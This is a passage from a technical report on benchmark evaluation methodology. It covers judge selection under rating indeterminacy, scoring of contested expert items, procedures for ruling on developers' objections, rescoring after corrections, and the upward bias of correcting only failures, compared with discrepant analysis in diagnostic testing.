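Choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners would reinforce this pattern. A judge that copied A's marks on the three answers would be 3.7 points away from the examiners' average, compared with 1.6 points for a judge that copied B's. The owner would therefore reject the judge that shared A's reading. Although no examiner gave any of these answers a 5, a judge that gave all three a 5 would do best, at 0.2 points away, because the examiners' average falls between two defensible readings.

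High agreement among judges can hide a dispute among experts. The three judges studied in detail had an alpha of 0.77 across all 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so almost all of the gap came from the judges taking the same side in a single dispute that divided the examiners.

The evidence comes from only three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner, and the 26 judges' opinions are not independent. The examiners never exchanged reasons, so A might have raised the marks after hearing from B and C. The case also differs from the situation German law addresses, because these candidates had not defended an unusual conclusion and the dispute was about how to grade an omission.

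The Bar Council could end the dispute by adding a sentence to its rules about missing citations. But more legal research would not show whether graders should deduct two points or eight for the omission. Someone with authority over the exam would have to decide what it is supposed to reward.

### When one expert would accept two marks

A single expert can also be undecided. A physician may think that "met" and "not met" are both reasonable for a criterion, but the marking form usually allows only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy* and distinguishes a *forced choice*, in which the marker picks one option, from a *response set*, in which the marker lists every option that seems reasonable.

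A forced choice between "met" and "not met" does not record whether a physician would also have accepted the other mark. If every physician picks "not met", they may all think that only "not met" is right, or they may all accept both marks and pick "not met" out of caution.

This can lead an owner to choose the wrong judge. Suppose physicians mark 100 answers on one criterion. On 70 answers only one mark is reasonable, and on 30 both are. When the physicians have to choose on those 30, they always pick "not met". Judge P finds exactly the same marks reasonable as the physicians do, but picks "met" when it has to choose. Judge Q also accepts both marks on the 30 answers and picks "not met", but it is wrong on 10 of the other 70:

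| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when everyone must pick one mark | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement on which marks are reasonable | 100% | 90% |

The usual test would select Q over P, although Q makes real mistakes, all of them on answers where the physicians see only one reasonable mark. P differs from the physicians only in how it breaks ties.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, which covered qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. Judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. They measured performance by how well the judges did in later use, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many outputs have a certain quality.

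In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues show how this happens on a test of how fluently models write summaries. They estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option would also accept the positive one, and the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 between judges. One common way of comparing marks favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

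The main weakness of these experiments is that the human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the response sets using the range of behaviour they had measured in the models. The results show that the problem can be serious, but not how often human experts would accept more than one mark. None of the tasks were medical or legal, and the method works only for separate options, not for a continuous scale.

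Their first recommendation is to tell markers what to do when several options seem reasonable, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe". If that isn't possible, the owner should collect response sets and compare them directly. For a yes-or-no criterion, let $h$ hold two numbers for an answer: the share of experts who find "met" reasonable and the share who find "not met" reasonable. Let $j$ hold the same two numbers for repeated runs of the judge. The judge's error is then

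$$\text{error} = \text{average over answers of } \left[(j_{\text{met}} - h_{\text{met}})^2 + (j_{\text{not met}} - h_{\text{not met}})^2\right]$$

The two shares can add up to more than 1 because an expert may accept both marks. In the example above, the error would be zero for judge P but not for Q.

An owner who already has forced choices doesn't need to start again. In the experiments, about 100 forced choices paired with response sets were enough to estimate the relationship between the two, with results almost as good as having response sets for every answer. In the Thai study, response sets could have shown whether examiner A considered 7 points indefensible or merely too generous.

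### Scoring contested items

Once an item is known to be contested, the benchmark's owner has to decide how it affects the score. Suppose a benchmark has 80 settled items and 20 contested ones, and on each contested item 70% of experts favour one answer and 30% favour another. Model X gets 72 settled items right and gives the majority answer on all 20 contested items. Model Y gets 76 settled items right but gives the majority answer on only 6 contested items and the minority answer on the other 14.

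| Treatment of the contested items | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the majority answer as correct | 92% | 82% |
| Drop them | 90% | 95% |
| Accept both answers | 92% | 96% |
| Weight each answer by its share of experts | 86% | 84.4% |
| Report them apart | 90% on settled items; majority answer on 20 of 20 contested items | 95% on settled items; majority answer on 6 of 20 contested items |

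Model Y knows more of the settled material, but it loses under two of the treatments because it often sides with the minority.

Dropping contested items is simple, and doing so makes every remaining mark easier to defend. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of HLE questions after its audit. Dropping contested items suits a test of established facts. But in medicine and law, a lot of expert work consists of handling questions without a settled answer, and a benchmark that drops them no longer tests that skill.

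Accepting several answers is closest to the German rule. This approach requires experts to decide in advance which answers are defensible and to review new ones that appear later. It also makes guessing easier, since more answers count as correct. Grading the quality of the argument can reduce this problem, and rubric writers should specify whether an answer that merely lists both positions earns full credit.

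Weighting each answer by the share of experts who support it keeps more information about how the experts divided, but that share is very uncertain when there are only a few experts. With three experts, a single change of mind moves an answer's weight by 33 percentage points. Weighting also treats popularity as quality. In the example, an excellent argument for the minority answer would earn only 30% of the credit, even though a defensible answer should lose points only for weaknesses in its argument. No model could score 100% either, since even the majority answer earns only 70% on each contested item.

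Borgohain and Mariathas suggest metrics that separate consensus cases from contested ones, so that readers can tell a model's capability from its agreement with one group of physicians. This is usually the safest choice when the experts' disagreement is itself of interest. The main score is based on items with settled answers, and readers can see which side a model takes on the others. However, the results are harder to rank, and a small number of contested items gives only a rough picture of a model's tendencies.

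## Handling objections from the developers being evaluated

Benchmark owners hear about many disputed marks through complaints from developers whose models lost points. These complaints are often right, because developers read their models' failed answers closely to find weaknesses to fix, and are therefore likely to notice when a good answer scored zero. Owners have hundreds of items and dozens of models to look after, and rarely study any single answer that carefully.

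A developer has reason to object only to false fails. If the benchmark's owner corrects only those errors, scores drift upwards even when every objection is valid. A developer may also ask for the correction that favours its own model's answer when another would be just as defensible.

### A procedure for ruling on objections

An owner can benefit from developers' close reading without letting them decide their own marks. The steps below adapt the adjudication procedure from the previous section to a complaint from an interested party:

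1. **The developer files a specific objection.** It names the item, the benchmark version and the part at fault (the question, the key, a criterion or the judge's mark). It includes the model's full answer, the evidence and the correction it wants.
2. **The owner prepares a blind file.** This contains the disputed answer and several other models' answers to the same item, including some that passed, all without names.
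3. **Independent experts mark the answers, then read the objection.** They did not write the item and do not work for any evaluated developer. They see the question and its sources, but not the original marks, the developer's name or the effect on the ranking. After marking, they read the objection and a reply from the item's author, and rule.
4. **The owner looks for the same fault elsewhere.** The search covers other items and answers that gained from the fault.
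5. **The owner logs the ruling.** The log includes rejected objections, so that readers can see how often each developer objects and succeeds.
6. **The owner scores every model again on the corrected item**, whoever objected.

The first step resembles the standard that Xiao and Cai (2026) set for their own findings in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, an audit of nine public benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules to cases. Each finding needed a *witness* (the case, passage or program run that shows the fault), a comparison or source that isolates the fault, and an account of how the fault affects the marks.

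Even careful reviewers sometimes suspect errors in correct answer keys. Xiao and Cai examined a key that answers "yes" to whether a person can request permission to appeal to a higher tribunal. The answer looked wrong because the rules attach deadlines and other conditions. Xiao and Cai didn't change it because the question was about requesting permission, not getting it. A developer whose model had answered "no" might have been harder to persuade that the key was correct.

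Experts can also confirm a fault but refuse the correction that the developer wants. Suppose a developer objects to a mark on the warfarin item from the first section. Its model wrote, "Ask your doctor before taking ibuprofen," and the judge deducted 4 points for suggesting ibuprofen. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.3, corrected in 2.4 |
| Objection | The ibuprofen penalty hit an answer that sent the user to a doctor first |
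| Correction requested | Delete the penalty |
| Ruling | Fault confirmed, deletion refused |
| Reason | Unsupervised ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but advice to ask a doctor first is sound |
| New wording | "Suggests taking ibuprofen or a similar drug without first consulting a doctor" |
| Effect | The judge marked all 12 models' stored answers again. Three gained 4 points and one lost 4 |

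The model that lost points had called ibuprofen "an option", which the judge had not counted as a suggestion under the rubric's old wording. The developer that objected had no reason to mention that answer, and the benchmark's owner found it only by regrading every model's answers.

A correction needs its own test because it can miss the reported fault. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, one task requires the model to tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budgets cover it. A contributor pointed out that the grading script checked the totals but not the budget decisions. The resulting change clarified the task's wording about the totals but left the script unchanged. Xiao and Cai then wrote replies with the correct totals but all three budget decisions reversed, and the script gave them full marks.

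### OSWorld's 300 corrections

OSWorld has the best public record of a benchmark owner working through developers' reports. It tests computer use rather than expert knowledge. A model operates ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet or a browser, and scripts check the result.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes corrections to the OSWorld benchmark. The group had spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, outside organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot, still pointed out about 300 problems. A team of about ten people took roughly two months to fix them.

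Some faults occurred because websites changed their layout, blocked automated visitors, or, in the case of a speed-testing site, removed the export button that one task depended on. Others came from timing, such as when a script tried to position the cursor before the document had opened.

The remaining kinds of problem also occur in other expert benchmarks. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as a request for a "purple" background that did not specify the shade. Some answer keys were too narrow. One task asked the model to join two data files without saying what to do with the second header row, so several results were reasonable. A few tasks were labeled "infeasible" only because their authors had not thought of a solution. One of these asked for a change to a code editor's background, which a model could make by installing an extension.

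To keep scores as continuous as possible, XLANG Lab preferred to change the scoring scripts and rewrote task instructions only when it saw no alternative. For the joined files, the scoring now has to accept every valid method. Changing the scripts first is a sensible default, because when the wording stays the same, a model's earlier answers are also answers to the new version of the test.

However, it does push the scripts toward leniency. Many of the listed changes relax the marking, such as by tolerating colour differences or ignoring currency signs. Each may be right, but the developers who reported faults had little reason to report scripts that were too generous. XLANG Lab published a log of its fixes, which lets outsiders check individual decisions. The lab credits 11 students with the specific repairs. It also thanks the outside organisations for feedback and for taking part in the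 fixes, but doesn't separate the two roles, as an owner following the procedure above would.

After the repairs, XLANG Lab reran the leading models. The best system completed 60.76% of the tasks, which the lab describes as 84.4% of human performance. But the human figure of about 72% comes from the original study. Human baselines need the same corrections as models' scores, because if the old scripts also failed some people's correct work, the human score should rise too and the gap would be wider than reported.

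XLANG Lab also says that benchmark owners hear about few faults because most people who found one had no reason to report it. Some fixed the fault in their own copy, and others changed tasks to get higher scores, so published results stopped being comparable. The lab responded by running the agents itself for a verified leaderboard, or by examining the records if a trusted institution had run its own. Under this system, a developer's correction counts only once it is in the shared version.

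### Legal vendors that never saw the questions

Vals AI, the company behind Legal Research Bench, gave developers much less access in an earlier study, its *VLAIR* report on legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI posed the questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers.

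Vals AI did not give the vendors the questions and required them to remain blind throughout the study, so they could not tune their products for the test or dispute individual marks while it was under way. This protection is imperfect because most of the questions passed through the vendors' own servers. Vals AI and each vendor tested their connection beforehand, which is a good way to prevent disputes about technical failures. Even so, two of the products returned nothing on a few questions.

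Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Vals AI removed links to private databases because they would have identified the product. At least two people marked each answer, and a third checked every zero, so developers didn't have to object to get their products' worst marks reviewed. This check could find answers that were wrongly failed, but not ones that were wrongly passed, since full marks didn't trigger it.

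The markers could also depart from a reference answer that had small errors or omissions. This protects a correct answer immediately, but two markers may depart from the same reference answer in different ways. Markers also need to record their reasons. ChatGPT did not attempt a question about campaign contribution limits, but the markers still gave it an average of half a point. Vals AI wrote in its commentary that this was "for unknown reasons".

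After the first Vals report, in February 2025, two vendors instead responded publicly, in statements that the legal technology news site Artificial Lawyer published as *vLex + Vecflow Comment on Vals AI Study Results*. Vecflow emphasised the tasks on which its product beat the lawyers and added that the product had improved a lot in the six months since the test. vLex was "quite pleased" with its results but pointed out that the tasks did not draw on its large legal database.

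vLex's comment is about validity, because it concerns how much of the product's work the tasks represent. Vecflow's is about how quickly results go out of date. Neither company disputes a mark in these comments, so an adjudicator has nothing to rule on and no reason to change the scores, but both comments should appear next to them.

### The right to withdraw

Vals AI let each vendor withdraw before publication. Some vendors that had signed up for the legal research part of the first study dropped out when that part became a separate report. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. The article suggests that large companies have more to lose from a narrow defeat, and mentions complaints that three months is too long a gap between testing and publication.

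Withdrawals can raise the average published score. Suppose five products score 60%, 66%, 72%, 76% and 78%, and lawyers score 69%. If the developers of the two products that scored below the lawyers withdraw them, the average published score rises from 70% to 75%, and every product in the report beats the lawyers. In the actual study, the four AI products scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers scored 69%. These results are valid for those four products but are weak evidence about legal AI products in general.

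Withdrawals can also leave too few products to compare. In the first study, the legal AI company Harvey withdrew from a task on searching company filings, and Vecflow then described its own product as the "sole competitor".

Some vendors would probably refuse to take part if they couldn't withdraw, and an evaluator may need their permission to test a product. One compromise is to let vendors withdraw only before they know their scores. If that is too strict, the benchmark's owner could publish the number of withdrawals and the withdrawn scores without names, though with very few vendors, even an unnamed score might reveal which vendor it belongs to.

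### How BioASQ reviews every answer

Developers' complaints matter less if experts examine all the answers anyway. BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, comes close to this. Biomedical experts write the questions, along with answers and supporting passages from the research literature. *BioASQ Synergy* reports that after the competition, the same experts assess the systems' responses and can improve their own original material.

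The first scores are therefore provisional. In 2026, the main question-answering task had 280 new questions and received 821 submissions from 45 teams. In *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026) label the results preliminary until the experts have assessed the responses and added any missing documents, parts of answers and synonyms to the key.

If an answer key lists only the gene name TP53, a system that answers "p53" may get no credit until an expert adds the synonym. The correction then helps every team that gave that answer. *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025) warns that the provisional scores probably underestimate the best systems on questions that ask for a name or a list, because the key may lack terms that participants submitted.

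The big advantage of this method over a complaints procedure is that a small team's unusual answer gets the same attention as a large company's. The expert also sees answers that passed. But the expert who wrote the question is reviewing their own key, and may defend it or overlook the same point twice. An independent second reviewer for rejected answers would help. The review also covers only the answers that participants gave, so a later system with a new correct answer can still lose marks.

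The answer key also depends on which experts wrote it. The best systems' provisional scores for finding relevant passages averaged 0.095 in 2026, compared with 0.244 in 2025. Nentidis and colleagues suggest a link between this drop and the new experts, who wrote 64% of the questions and had not contributed to the training data. A drop like this doesn't show that the systems got worse.

Another BioASQ task, Synergy, gives teams the experts' feedback during the competition. Over four rounds, systems propose sources and answers on developing medical topics, and experts judge which are useful. By the end of the 2026 edition, systems had produced at least one answer as good as a reference answer for 48 of 66 questions. This is a productive way to build an answer key, but the later scores partly measure how well teams used the feedback, so they do not show how the systems would do on questions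 without it. To limit this problem, the organisers give credit in each round only for newly found sources.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows the problem with giving one evaluated developer access that the others lack. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. Epoch AI may test any model on them, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

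Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI says the organisation should have pushed harder to be transparent with the mathematicians. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the material.

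To allow an independent test, Epoch AI keeps some of the material back. As of GPT-5.4's release, the division was:

| Private problems | OpenAI has the question | OpenAI has the solution | GPT-5.4 Pro, solutions available to OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290) | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (48) | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those problems in Tiers 1–3 and much worse on them in Tier 4, but Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. Similarly, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post reports that five of the eight problems the earlier GPT-5 Pro had solved were among the 20 held out.

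These results show no evidence of cheating, but the held-out sets are too small to rule out a modest advantage. For Tiers 1–3, a 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −5 to +25 points. The held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the rest. Measuring the same gap for other developers' models would help to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of access. OpenAI also has the Tiers 1–3 questions whose solutions Epoch AI holds back, and it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

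Access to the problems and solutions also makes it easier for OpenAI to challenge official answers, even if it never trains on the problems. OpenAI can compare a failed answer with the official solution and point to an error in that solution. A rival can only insist that its own answer is right, and only if it knows which problem its model failed. OpenAI is not known to have abused this advantage, but the risk exists. A benchmark's owner can reduce it by giving all developers the same access to a disputed item. The owner would then have to retire the item after ruling on the objection, because developers may train models on it.

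### Rescoring old answers or collecting new ones

After accepting a correction, the owner has to decide whether the models' stored answers are still usable. Xiao and Cai propose that the owner can rescore an old answer if the model would have received exactly the same question and material. If either changes, the model needs a new attempt.

They measured the effect of three corrections of the first kind, without changing any answers:

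| Correction | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax, wrong key (correct out of 300) | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| LegalBench SARA, faulty scorer (correct out of 96) | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| ConditionalQA, missing answers ignored (average score) | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

In RuleArena Tax, the instructions require entering zero if a subtraction on the tax form is negative. The program that made the answer key skipped this step, which affected 27 answers.

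The scorer for the SARA tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. GPT-6 Luna ranked first of the three models before the scorer was corrected and last afterward, although Xiao and Cai caution that one answer per question can't establish a stable ranking.

The ConditionalQA correction lowered two models' scores. The old scoring program skipped any question without a prediction, so failing to produce a readable answer did not lower a model's score. GPT-6 Luna was missing predictions for 24 of the 285 questions, and Gemma for 53. A developer whose model had many missing answers would have had no reason to report this fault.

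Other corrections change the prompt. One LegalBench question asks about a tax bill but leaves out the table of tax rates. The model answered without the table, so its old answer can't show how it would have used the rates.

Errors in a benchmark's material can also lead a model to a wrong answer, which rescoring can't fix. OpenExempt, a bankruptcy law benchmark, gives models some intermediate amounts as if they were already solved. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of its cases and collected new answers. Haiku 5.5 got 50 right with the original amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and 69 with no amounts supplied. The other two models also got all 69 right when no amounts were supplied.

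A change of rule is easy to mistake for a clarification. SOP-Bench tests whether models follow companies' written procedures. A user reported that in one set of 200 cases, nine answer keys contradicted the rule to follow the highest score, and two more cases were ties. In one of the nine, an account had four points for "no violation" and three for misleading advertising, so the correct response under the rule was to take no action, but the key gave account closure as the answer.

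The maintainers kept the answer keys and changed the rule, so that any sufficiently supported ground for closure now takes priority. All 200 keys were then consistent with the rule. The maintainers called this a clarification, but a model that had correctly followed the old rule would have given a different answer. Responses given under the old rule don't fairly test whether a model can follow the new one, so every model needs to be run again.

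Sometimes nobody can supply a correct key. One ConditionalQA question is whether a company may make 25 people redundant without a consultation, and the key is an unconditional yes. The guidance doesn't support that answer, but the case doesn't specify whether a partial consultation took place or whether one would be enough. The benchmark's owner can exclude such a question, provided they report the number of questions before and after the exclusion.

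New attempts cost money and require continued access to the model. Vals AI found that two of its legal research questions named the wrong jurisdiction. It corrected the first and collected new answers from every participant. The vendors had ended its access by the time it found the second, so it dropped the question. Three of the four AI products and the lawyers had identified the mistake and answered under the right law, but Vals AI had not meant to test whether they could do so.

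Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections made on the same day in January 2026, one to a faulty grader and one to a faulty question. Epoch AI regraded the stored answers to the first problem, and GPT-5 Pro and several settings of GPT-5.2 gained credit. It gave the corrected version of the second problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Epoch AI then changed the benchmark's version number to 1.1.4.

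All the models that gained were OpenAI's. When that happens, regrading every model's stored answers is the right way to avoid favouring one developer. The 10% threshold saved money but was slightly unfair to weaker models, which had no chance to solve the corrected problem. With 48 problems, solving it would have added about 2 percentage points to a model's score.

Rescoring is possible only if the benchmark's owner keeps every model's full answers, along with the exact question, answer key or rubric, judge and settings behind each score. If a question has changed and a model is no longer available to answer it, the model's old score should stay under the old version number.

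## How one-sided correction distorts scores

As the previous section noted, scores drift upwards when a benchmark's owner corrects only the errors that developers report. Simple arithmetic shows how large the drift is.

### Reviewing only the failures

In the 200-answer example from the section on judges, the model got 120 answers right. The judge failed 24 of those and passed 12 wrong ones, so it reported 108 passes, or 54%. Suppose experts now reread all 92 failures without making a single mistake. They give credit to the 24 right answers, and the score rises to 66%, although the true score is 60%:

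| | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks | 96 | 12 | 54% |
| After a review of the failures | 120 | 12 | 66% |
| After a review of all 200 answers | 120 | 0 | 60% |

The experts fixed 24 of the judge's 36 mistakes, but the score is still 6 points off. They corrected all 24 false fails and left the 12 false passes in place. Before the review, the false passes offset half of the false fails, so the score was 6 points too low. With no false fails left to offset them, the false passes now make the score 6 points too high.

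Let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers and $f$ the *false-pass rate*, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. After a perfect review of the failures, all the right answers pass, along with a share $f$ of the wrong ones:

$$\text{score} = \theta + f(1-\theta)$$

The excess is therefore $f(1-\theta)$, the false-pass rate times the share of wrong answers. In the example, it is 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 percentage points.

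Reviewing only the failures brings the score closer to the truth if false fails outnumber false passes by more than two to one, and moves it further away if the ratio is lower. In the example the ratio is exactly two to one, so the original and reviewed scores are off by the same amount. A program that rejects equivalent formulas, like PHYBench's, probably produces far more false fails than false passes, so reviewing its failures makes the score much more accurate. With a lenient judge, the same review could make the score less accurate.

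The excess is also larger for weaker models, because they give more wrong answers. With the same false-pass rate, a model with a true score of 30% would get 10.5 points too many, and one with a true score of 90% would get 1.5 too many. The measured gap between them would be 51 points instead of 60.

Real reviewers also make mistakes, and when they review only answers marked as failures, any mistake that changes a mark raises the score. If they wrongly accepted 5% of the 68 answers that deserved to fail, they would add nearly 2 more points to the score.

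### Deleting flawed items

The same thing happens when the owner deletes items instead of changing marks. Suppose a model passes 100 items and fails 100, with 20 flawed items in each group. A model can pass a flawed item by making the same mistake as the author of the key, or by guessing which meaning of an ambiguous question the author intended.

Suppose a model passes 100 of a benchmark's 200 items, including 20 of the 40 that are flawed. If the benchmark's owner deletes only the 20 flawed items that the model failed, the model's score rises from 50% to 100/180, or 55.6%. If the owner deletes all 40 flawed items, the score is 80/160, still 50%. The model did equally well on the sound items in both cases.

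This matters for four of Ansari and colleagues' six physics benchmarks, where they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.

The distortion is smaller if flawed items are less common among the passes. With 20 flawed items among the failures and only 5 among the passes, the full clean-up gives 95/175, or 54.3%, so the one-sided score is 1.3 points too high. But the owner can't know this without looking at some of the passes.

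### When only one developer objects

One-sided correction can also change a ranking. Suppose models A and B both have a true score of 60%, and the judge makes the same number of mistakes on each as in the first example, so both have a reported score of 54%. Each has 24 false fails, 12 of them on items where the other model also has a false fail.

Only A's developer objects, and it reports all 24 of A's false fails. The owner confirms the faults, corrects the keys and regrades both models. A gains 24 answers, or 12 points. B gains only on the 12 shared items, or 6 points. Its other 12 false fails remain because nobody has reported them:

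| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 60% | 60% |
| Before any objection | 54% | 54% |
| Only A's developer objects | 66% | 60% |
| Both developers object | 66% | 66% |
| Both object, and the owner also finds the false passes | 60% | 60% |

Regrading every model, as the previous section recommended, cuts the unfair gap from 12 points to 6, but it can't help B on items that nobody has questioned. The gap could be wider than 6 points if B had matched a wrong key on some of the items that A's developer reported, because correcting those keys would lower B's score.

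Six points is a lot near the top of a ranking. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 were only 3 points apart on the corrected HLE-Physics questions.

If both developers object, the models are tied again, but both scores are 6 points too high. A ranking can therefore be fair even when every score in it is inflated.

### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Medical researchers argued about the same problem in the 1990s. New tests could detect the DNA of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium. Researchers usually judged such tests against cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the organism. Culture misses some infections, so when a new test correctly detected one of these, the result counted as a false positive.

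Many researchers dealt with this through *discrepant analysis*. They ran a further test on specimens where the new test and culture disagreed, changed the culture result if the further test contradicted it, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. They assumed that both results were right wherever the new test and culture agreed.

Reviewing a benchmark's failures has the same structure. The model's answer corresponds to the new test, the answer key to culture, and the expert's review to the further test. A failed answer is a disagreement between the model's answer and the key.

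*The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996, *The Lancet*) argued that the resulting estimates are too high even if the further test is perfect. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* likewise found that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, later advised against the practice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In an invented example with 220 people, a new test and an imperfect standard agree on 211. A perfect test is then used on the other nine and agrees with the new test on eight. Revising the standard's results to match the perfect test raises its agreement with the new test from 95.9% to 99.5%.

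The guidance also gives the true condition of all 220 people. In seven cases, the new test and the standard had agreed but were both wrong. The full counts show how far each method is from the truth:

| | Truth | Compared with the imperfect standard | After resolving the nine disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results correct | 96.4% | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| Sensitivity (people with the condition who test positive) | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
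| Specificity (people without the condition who test negative) | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |

Overall accuracy was only half a point too low before the nine extra tests and about 3 points too high after them. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise agreement, because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. On a benchmark, flipping a coin for each of the 92 failures in the first example would raise the score from 54% to about 77%.

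### The case for discrepant analysis

Replies to Hadgu's criticism include the letters *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis* (Schachter, Stamm and Quinn, 1996) and *Bias in the evaluation of DNA‐amplification tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (Chernesky, Sellors and Mahony, 1998).

The best argument for discrepant analysis is that leaving a faulty standard uncorrected also causes errors. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of infections but appears to detect only 67.1% because the standard is faulty.

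*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) compared the bias from discrepant analysis with the bias from relying on culture alone, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. For specificity, the bias from discrepant analysis was small and generally less than that from culture alone. The case for discrepant analysis was weaker for sensitivity, where the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

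FDA's invented figures happen to fit this pattern. The extra tests bring the specificity estimate closer to the true value, from 2.2 points too low to 0.6 points too high, but make the sensitivity estimate much less accurate.

Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejects the claim about specificity and gives a published example in which the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity are clearly too high. Hadgu also objects on principle that a new test should have no part in deciding who is really ill. In discrepant analysis it does, because its results determine which specimens are checked again. A model similarly influences its own benchmark if the answer key is checked only when the model fails.

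Hawkins and colleagues have the most convincing answer on the size of the bias, which is that either method's estimate can be closer to the truth, depending on the standard's errors. The two-to-one rule for false fails and false passes is a simple case of this.

The practice continues, although experts typically advise against it, according to the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 conflicting results and reported that agreement on positive cases had "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated its conflicting results but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

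Benchmark owners can't follow the second example exactly, because they shouldn't leave a key in place once they know it is wrong. But they can publish the original score beside the corrected one and say that nobody has checked the answers that passed.

### BioEVAL's blinded audit

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) checked both hard and easy questions in *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark written by 22 research groups. After 21 models had answered its 380 multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked the 20 that the fewest models got right (at most three models each) and 20 that every model got right. They shuffled the 40 together and sent them to experts from 17 groups without saying which were which.

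The experts cast 231 votes, with a median of five per question:

| | 20 hardest questions | 20 easiest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | 4 | 15 |
| Revise | 14 | 5 |
| Remove | 2 | 0 |
| Share of votes to keep | 36% | 78% |

Of the 20 hardest questions, 16 needed a change, compared with 5 of the 20 easiest. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0012). The experts blamed many of the near-universal failures on ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or questions with more than one defensible answer.

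Reviewers who look for faults will usually find some. If Ye and colleagues had sent out only the hard questions, nobody could have told how many of the 16 requests came from fussy reviewers. Reviewers made 5 requests on the easy questions, which suggests that fussiness explains at most part of the result for the hard questions.

They also show that a question can be flawed even when every model gives the expected answer. An audit of failures would have missed these five questions. However, "revise" can mean a small change of wording, so the five requests don't prove that any model received credit for a wrong answer.

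Ye and colleagues withheld all 21 questions and recalculated the scores on the other 359 without rerunning the models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90%. If it had failed all 16 of the withheld hard questions and passed the five easy ones, it would have scored about 86% on the full set. Withholding only the hard questions would have raised that to 90.1%, so also withholding the easy ones lowered the score by only about a tenth of a point.

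The effect is small because the audit covered only 20 of the more than 300 questions that the model got right. The experts did not review the 340 questions between the two extremes, and the fault rates at the extremes are a poor guide to the rate in the middle.

### Checking a random sample of passes

The most direct remedy is for experts to review some of the passes as well. FDA's guidance likewise requires researchers to check at least some of the cases in which the new test and the standard agree if they want to estimate the test's accuracy without bias.

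In the first example, suppose the experts review all 92 failures and a random 36 of the 108 passes. They would expect to find about 4 false passes. Because they checked a third of the passes, the owner estimates 12 false passes in total:

$$\text{score} = \frac{108 + 24 - 108 \times \frac{4}{36}}{200} = \frac{120}{200} = 60\%$$

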